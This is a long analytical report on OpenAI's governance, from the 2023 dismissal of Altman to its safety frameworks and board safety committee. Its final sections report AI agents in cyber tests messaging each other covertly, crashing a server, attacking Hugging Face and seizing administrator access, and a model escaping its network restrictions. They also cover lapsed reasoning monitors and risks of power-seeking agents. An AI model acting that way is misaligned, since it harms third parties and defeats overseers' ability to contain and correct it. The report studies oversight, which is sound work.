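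Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. Gold and Delouya report that when Musk's lawyer listed the accusations at the trial, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them. Musk owned a competing AI company, and his lawyers used the former directors' and executives' testimony to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

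### Five days in November

According to Brockman's account in Fortune (2023), Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday, 17 November, with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him the board was dismissing him. The board announced the decision almost at once, and Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

In its statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no example. OpenAI (2023) named Murati as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay as president, but he resigned that evening.

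On Saturday, 18 November, employees and investors asked what Altman had done, but the directors still gave no details. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices. The only explanation employees had left was a quarrel between Altman and the board.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. An employee who expected to sell $2m of shares could lose most of that if researchers left and the deal fell through. Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return.

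On Sunday, 19 November, Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to rehire him, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. They also approached Anthropic about a merger, which did not happen. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

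On Monday, 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Murati was the first to sign, according to the magazine China Entrepreneur's (2026) summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati later testified that she had supported Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

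A company lawyer told Toner that the directors could be breaking their legal duties if OpenAI collapsed, and she regarded this as intimidation (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She replied that even the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission" (The Decoder, *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*). Her reply was defensible as a statement about the nonprofit's duties, since the directors had promised to put humanity's interests ahead of the company's survival. Employees quoted it in their letter as proof that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI.

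**Tuesday, 21 November.** Late that evening, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The departing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a seat, and OpenAI agreed to an investigation of the dismissal. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

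The directors kept their legal power throughout these five days. The board had four members after Altman and Brockman left it, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority when Sutskever changed sides. No shareholder could vote them out. They could have refused to reinstate Altman and let most of the staff leave.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers were overseeing the investigation and had hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions, and its directors expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

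WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what it told investors. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor said the review also found that the directors had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, a criticism that Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) also reports.

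These conclusions do not clear Altman as fully as OpenAI's expression of confidence might suggest. A board can properly dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if his conduct does not force it to. Toner said the reason was a loss of trust, not AI safety. But the two overlap if the board distrusted Altman partly because it had received wrong information about which safety reviews had taken place.

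The investigation was independent of the people who had dismissed Altman, but less clearly independent of Altman himself, because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought him back. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the full report inside or outside the company. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how closely the lawyers examined the disputed Deployment Safety Board approvals.

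### Why the decision did not last

The directors prepared badly. They chose an interim chief executive who within two days wanted Altman back, and they had no answer ready for employees who asked what he had done. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors could have interviewed Altman, obtained a firm commitment from a successor, and explained at least one specific incident to senior staff and Microsoft.

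Each of these steps carried a risk. Toner has said that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected its plans, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Interviewing him first would have given him time to rally employees and investors before the vote. Publishing evidence could have exposed the executives who had confided in the directors. These risks explain the secrecy before the vote better than the silence afterwards. After the announcement, Altman's supporters could describe the dismissal however they liked, and the directors had given staff no reason to doubt those descriptions.

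Even a well-prepared board would have struggled against Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its offer meant that researchers who might have hesitated to resign could expect to keep working together on similar models. Each new signature on the employees' letter also made it riskier to be left behind.

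The letter is a poor measure of how many employees thought the board was wrong about Altman. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reviews an interview in which Toner said that staff were told they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they did not sign. Taylor has pointed out that more than 95% of employees asked for Altman's reinstatement. Both accounts can be true, since an employee might distrust Altman and still prefer his return to losing their job and shares.

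Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, attribute the conflict to OpenAI's design. OpenAI raised money from investors who wanted a profit, then let self-appointed directors decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission. The agreements investors signed stopped them from claiming that their returns came first, but did not oblige anyone to keep supplying money and computers, or employees to stay.

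As a last resort, the directors were legally free to let OpenAI collapse, but its researchers would probably have rebuilt much of its work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no control over it. Letting the company collapse might have been consistent with the mission if development had stopped, but it made much less sense if development was going to continue elsewhere.

The structure might still have worked in other cases. Removing a popular founder is about the hardest test a board can face, because staff must choose between two leaders. Delaying one model threatens far fewer people's jobs and wealth. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the chair of the safety committee OpenAI created in 2024 later testified that the committee had formally asked for two delays without meeting resistance. The events of 2023 are good evidence that a nonprofit board could not keep Altman out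 after losing the support of nearly everyone who worked for him, but weaker evidence about whether it could have blocked a release.

In late 2024 investors provided $6.6bn on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, replacing capped returns with ordinary shares. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so it could install a board willing to dismiss Altman again, though that board would still need to persuade the staff to stay.

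## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board safety committee

On 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after its directors agreed to reinstate Altman, OpenAI published a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. Under this procedure, employees review the evidence, management decides, and the directors can overrule management. OpenAI has since revised the procedure and created a committee of directors to oversee safety. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that committee's powers a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure.

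### One model's path to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the procedure, covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its three risk categories are biological and chemical risk, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. For example, a model that might help someone with basic training in biology make a known biological weapon would reach the High threshold for biological and chemical risk.

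Employees first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined user may find a way around refusals. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. In deciding, the group considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores.

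If the model has crossed the threshold, employees write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. For the invented model, OpenAI might train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and give full access only to verified scientists. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

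The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Management can reject the recommendation or decide without the SAG, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports, but the decision stands unless the board reverses it.

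When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the SAG makes the final decision. A model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report, so wrongly excluding one would remove every later check.

### Who appoints the group, and where dissent goes

OpenAI's management appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and management can reappoint them. Management could therefore drop a persistent critic by not reappointing them. It would not need board approval, which the OCC's standards require when a bank removes its chief risk officer.

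The April 2025 framework does not name the Safety Advisory Group's members. A spokesperson said the group had been led by Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI employee, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of safety leaders from across the company. They can probably spot a weak test faster than a part-time director could.

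Suppose three members consider the invented model's safeguards inadequate and the chair disagrees. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so management could receive a recommendation to release. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require minority views to be recorded or sent to the directors. It also does not require management to tell the SSC when it rejects the group's advice. The committee can ask for the records, but it has to suspect there is something to find. Toner was in this position when she asked for the paperwork on GPT-4.

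Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. However, management doesn't breach the framework by overruling the SAG, so an employee who thinks management judged badly may have no violation to report. Under the OCC's standards, by contrast, the disagreement itself is a reason to tell the board.

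### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also left the final decision to management, which could act without the SAG. But it gave the directors more information and a say in who joined the group.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the SAG | Management, in consultation with the board | Management |
| What the directors receive | A monthly risk report and the cases the SAG sends to management, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports they require |
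| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
| Condition for release | Remaining risk of "medium" or lower | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk at the High threshold |
| Risk categories | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |

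The 2023 document includes an example in which a newly trained model reaches "high" risk for persuasion. The chair of the SAG accepts the evidence and sends a plan to management, and the directors receive all the documents at the same time. The directors would therefore have had the SAG's reasoning even if management had rejected the plan, whereas under the 2025 text they might have to ask for it.

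Some of the revisions strengthened the process. In 2023 OpenAI planned to measure remaining risk by repeating its capability tests after adding safeguards. It later called this approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard directly. A model trained to refuse test questions can appear safe in these tests even if users can easily bypass the refusals, so the new method should give the SAG better evidence.

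OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. The SAG therefore no longer had to review a model's ability to persuade before release.

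Another new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause has some logic, because withholding a capability that everyone can already get elsewhere achieves little, but the people who judge whether the conditions apply would also profit from the release.

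The 2023 version assigned the testing and monthly reports to a dedicated Preparedness team. The 2025 version does not name a team for this work. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The April 2025 version required staff to halt development of such a model until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards,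 and left those safeguards for a later update.

### The committee's first four months

OpenAI's board created the SSC on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next major model. Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

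The board safety committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. Altman was a member, so he helped oversee decisions that he had made or delegated, and the five employees on the committee worked for him. But the employees knew how OpenAI tested its models, which most directors did not.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, announced that the SSC would become an independent committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman left. Obsolete asked about his departure, but OpenAI declined to comment. By April 2025 only two of the five employees on the original committee still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

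The reform gave the SSC, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with a safety concern. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model designed to reason step by step. It would receive regular technical reports, including on released models, and meet members of the safety and security teams. OpenAI's management would brief it on the evaluations of major models, so it still learned about a risky model mainly from the people who wanted to release it, though it could also question other staff.

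### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have separated its nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would have funded work in areas such as health care and education, but it would have had no special power over safety. The two attorneys general could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

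OpenAI eventually agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation (PBC). The details are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, and Delaware obtained very similar commitments.

On "safety and security issues", paragraph 8 requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, instead of balancing profit and purpose. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier invented example, they would have to ignore the $2bn from the release and count all $500bn of possible harm.

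This rule is stronger than anything in the ordinary law of directors' duties, but it does not make safety the only consideration. OpenAI's mission includes spreading the benefits of AI, so a director could argue in good faith that a medical model should come out early because it would save lives. A director could also argue that the mission needs revenue to pay for research. That argument would bring commercial interests back into the decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the director was really thinking of the shareholders.

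Under paragraph 9, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. Paragraph 11 confirms that it can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop it. The committee can therefore act on a danger that the Preparedness Framework overlooks. The framework, written six months earlier, says only that the board can reverse a decision.

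Paragraph 10 says the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information about AI safety as the company's directors. These rights prevent the directors from discussing a risk without the chair's knowledge, but they do not help if management has not told the directors about the risk.

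The agreement protects the committee's powers better than it protects the chair's position. OpenAI must notify California before it makes a material change to the SSC's authority, but it need not do so before replacing the chair. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but does not set a term or limit the reasons the nonprofit's board could remove him.

Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, models and advanced research, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the SSC could use this to have engineers repeat a doubtful test, if the board supported it.

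California can enforce these promises in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's executives must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To do so, they would need to know why the committee approved it, so the campaign wanted them to require written reasons at the time of each important decision.

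### Two boards with almost the same directors

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By September 2026 the overlap was nine out of ten, according to Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but because of this overlap, those directors would largely be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

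Paragraph 8 reduces this problem for safety decisions, because a director who serves on both boards must put the mission first on each. But someone still has to decide whether an issue counts as safety. If management wants to shorten testing to meet a launch date, the directors could treat this as a safety question or as ordinary scheduling. If they call it scheduling, they can take shareholders' interests into account.

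Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so one of the company's own employees helps teach the directors how to oversee it. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious directors could always keep the two roles separate.

By the campaign's count, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that also buy from OpenAI. The agreement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides whether a business relationship could compromise a director's judgment. A customer might want a new model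 quickly, but a bank also has a lot to lose from a model that helps hackers.

Paragraph 14 requires at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. In September, OpenAI had not named one. Even two such directors would be a small minority on a board of ten, but they could have more influence on the SSC. In November 2025, the committee's three members other than Kolter, its chair, all sat on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter would have needed two of them to stop a release.

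Shareholders can also remove a company director with two-thirds of the voting shares, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit holds 26%, so about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for a removal that it opposed. That percentage would fall if OpenAI issued more shares and the nonprofit's stake shrank.

The nonprofit also gains from the company's growth. It owns shares and has a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards fast releases. A director who serves only the nonprofit has no personal claim on the money but may still want it for medical research or other charitable work.

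### The unpublished approval right

Under paragraph 9, a contract will also give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because management can't release a model until the committee approves it, whereas a committee that can only halt releases must notice a problem in time to stop the model going out.

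OpenAI must give California the contract but has not published it. The memorandum says only that the right should be consistent with earlier practice. It refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the committee's powers, but that resolution is also unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions need approval, how early management must ask, or what happens if the committee does not answer.

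The gap matters most before release. Suppose OpenAI wants to let thousands of copies of an unreleased model write code on its internal network. The SSC oversees "model development", so OpenAI may need its approval. But the memorandum explicitly mentions halting only the release of a model or system, and OpenAI could argue that internal use is not a release. The contract might settle this, but the public and most employees cannot check.

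In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases". He said its work covered a broad range of issues, including biological weapons, stolen model weights and the effects of chatbots on mental health. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

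### Two requests for delay

Testifying in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026, Kolter said the SSC had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more information or data before a final review had also led to delays, and that management had not resisted.

This is the best public evidence that the committee has influenced releases. It also suggests that OpenAI's practice is stricter than its published framework, which lets the SSC review decisions but does not require a final review before every release. The informal delays may be more important than the two formal ones because they suggest that the directors' questions repeatedly changed decisions, which is the measure Rosenbacke and colleagues favour.

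The testimony excerpts quoted in Not For Private Gain do not identify the models, the length of the delays or the dangers that worried the committee, so they give little basis for judging how much it achieved. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing document or a three-month wait for better safeguards. It is also unclear how many models the committee approved without objection.

Kolter also spoke of requests, whereas the memorandum gives the committee authority to require action. Management may have agreed to the requests because it knew it had to, or because they were easy to meet. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the committee stop a release that management was determined to make.

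It is also unclear who helps the committee prepare. The directors work part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The SSC may get enough help from the company's employees, as paragraph 13 allows, but it would then be relying on people who report to management to check what management tells it.

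### A second framework to satisfy the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and objects to four differences:

- The newer document has no explicit rule to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold.
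- The older document commits OpenAI to outside testing in some circumstances, while the newer one says that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice.
- The SAG no longer has clear responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are adequate.
- The newer document mostly covers models released to the public. It covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might evade human oversight.

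The first and last differences are serious because they weaken the commitments that apply before release. The second is smaller than it looks because the Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI decide when a model warrants outside testing. The third is also smaller than it looks. The newer document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a release, so the SAG still advises and management still decides.

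In other respects the newer framework is broader. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1bn of damage, a threshold far below the one in the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also brings back manipulation as a category of risk, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. OpenAI must present material changes to the SSC and publish them within 30 days. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for oversight.

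When it published the newer document, before the campaign's criticism, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. On this account, the newer document is a legal minimum and does not replace the framework.

The critics are concerned about enforcement. California can fine a developer up to $1m per violation for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the state's law, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. If management continued to develop a model at the Critical threshold without adequate safeguards, it would violate the Preparedness Framework but might not violate the document that California can enforce. The SSC could still intervene if someone told its members in time.

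## OpenAI's safety committee during the incidents of 2026

On 12 May 2026, Kolter told a court about the SSC's two requests for delay. The same day, AI agents in OpenAI's test systems began leaving each other messages on an internal message board that nobody had authorised. Two months later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused its largest training run, released its first model rated Critical, stopped training again and shelved the next release. Very little is public about what the safety committee knew during these events, although much is now public about what the company did at each step.

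### Warnings before the attack

The agents were working on separate tasks in sandboxes, test environments meant to keep a model off the internet and away from other agents. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk and press coverage. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages in May but did not recognize their importance. On 27 June the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

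On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and accidentally wiped the message board while rebuilding the crashed service. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

OpenAI has not named the people who advised against stopping or who approved the restart. No public account shows that anyone told the SSC about the messages, the June finding or the crash.

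The decision to restart the tests was the one an informed committee could most easily have changed. Staff had known for ten days that agents in this evaluation were behaving suspiciously, and had since seen agents bring down a server. Even a director who knew nothing about hacking could have asked whether the tests should wait until someone could explain what had happened. But the SSC may have had no formal part in the decision, because this was an internal test rather than a release.

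The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time, because servers crash for many routine reasons and a committee that heard about every crash would soon stop reading the reports. One solution is to specify in advance which incidents staff must report to the directors, such as any in which a model reaches the internet without permission. Such a rule would probably have alerted the committee before July, since one employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

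### The attack and its discovery

The attack took place over the weekend of 11–13 July. About 700 agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

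Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so nobody could have asked the SSC to stop it. The important decisions came earlier. OpenAI explains in its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it ran the models with reduced safeguards to test their full cyber abilities, and that it had not instructed them to target Hugging Face. Testing this way makes sense because evaluators learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But containment and monitoring then have to prevent the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It has not said who decided to run the evaluations without them.

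The SSC's first documented role came after the attack, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate what the agents had done. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their report was the fullest outside account of the attack, but they produced it in a hurry. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Because there was so much material, the researchers gave a large share of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called "significantly worse" than that of human researchers.

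### Astra's Critical rating and release

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, would reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. eWeek reported that the company was also tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

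OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to get access later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical before publishing the framework update that was supposed to set out safeguards for such a model. The campaign Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised its protections, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI might reply that nobody can design good safeguards for an ability that no model yet has. The campaign also credits the company for pausing some work on Astra as the model approached the threshold.

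The SSC had no published standard for a Critical model, so it would have had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate while management was still inventing them, with a launch days away. A bank's risk committee, by contrast, can compare a deal with a limit that the board approved months earlier.

OpenAI announced each decision about Astra in the company's name. It has not published what the SAG recommended, and no public account shows whether the SSC approved the release, asked for changes or was only briefed. Kolter's testimony implies that the committee usually holds a final review, so it probably held one for Astra.

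### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training escaped its network restrictions and gained limited internet access by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches web addresses to computers. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an account OpenAI published in November.

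During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had hurt OpenAI competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The reports of the pause and the shelved release don't identify who proposed either step. The SSC may have insisted on them, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

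OpenAI became much more cautious between July and September. In July, it resumed its cyber evaluations three days after agents crashed a server. In September, one model's limited access to the internet was enough to halt work on all of OpenAI's most capable models. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious reason for the change. OpenAI was also under much closer public scrutiny by September, and its safety committee had a new member.

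OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. IT之家 reports that OpenAI placed this control in the systems that run the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own. It is unclear whether the SSC can give the order to stop itself or must ask management to give it.

### What the committee had to work with

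According to the outside investigation, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reviewing each for one minute would take almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The SSC's part-time members could not have examined that material themselves, so proper oversight required staff to do it for them.

No such staff are publicly known. When Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" at the trial, he was answering a question about whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He was right that the nonprofit does not need its own laboratory, but its committee has to question the company's research. To do that, it needs people who can read the research closely and do not work for the managers who want it approved. Not For Private Gain also found that the nonprofit had no chief executive, the person who might have hired such staff.

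The committee had relevant expertise. Kolter knew machine learning, and Nakasone, still a member in late 2025, knew cyber operations. Either could have recognised the danger in the June and July reports if he had received them.

OpenAI's safety staff were changing at the same time. Its head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, and the company reportedly broke up its Preparedness team in July as well, though it disputes this. It may only have changed reporting lines, but the SSC would still want to know who was now responsible for the dangerous-capability tests, because it relies on their results. The 2025 framework does not name a team for this work, so management could reassign it without having to explain the change to the directors.

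### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. His announcement came after the rating and first release of GPT-6 Astra and before the September pause.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. The first part of his argument is that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better models would then do more and better research, which would produce still better models, and progress could become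 extremely fast.

Second, developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can. Such an agent might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide its actions whenever that earns more reward. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical worry. Fast progress would leave less time to fix the problem and make failure more harmful.

He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, meant to show roughly how large he thinks the problem is.

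Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

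Christiano's appointment could change how the committee votes. If the three members who also sat on the company's board in late 2025 stayed, and the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano now need only one of their votes to stop a release. Christiano also has the technical knowledge to notice when a test that found nothing was weak. But he still depends on management for most of his information, and one more part-time member cannot do the work of a staff.

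Christiano's statement does not mention recusing himself from any decisions because of a conflict of interest, though the question could come up. He used to work at OpenAI, and METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. METR is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors, so a dispute between METR and management could reach a committee he sits on.

### Three commitments due in 2026

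Christiano's appointment may also have fulfilled OpenAI's promise to California and Delaware that, by late October, the nonprofit would have a second director, in addition to Kolter, who was not on the company's board. Christiano wrote only about the nonprofit's board. If he has no seat on the company's board, OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early.

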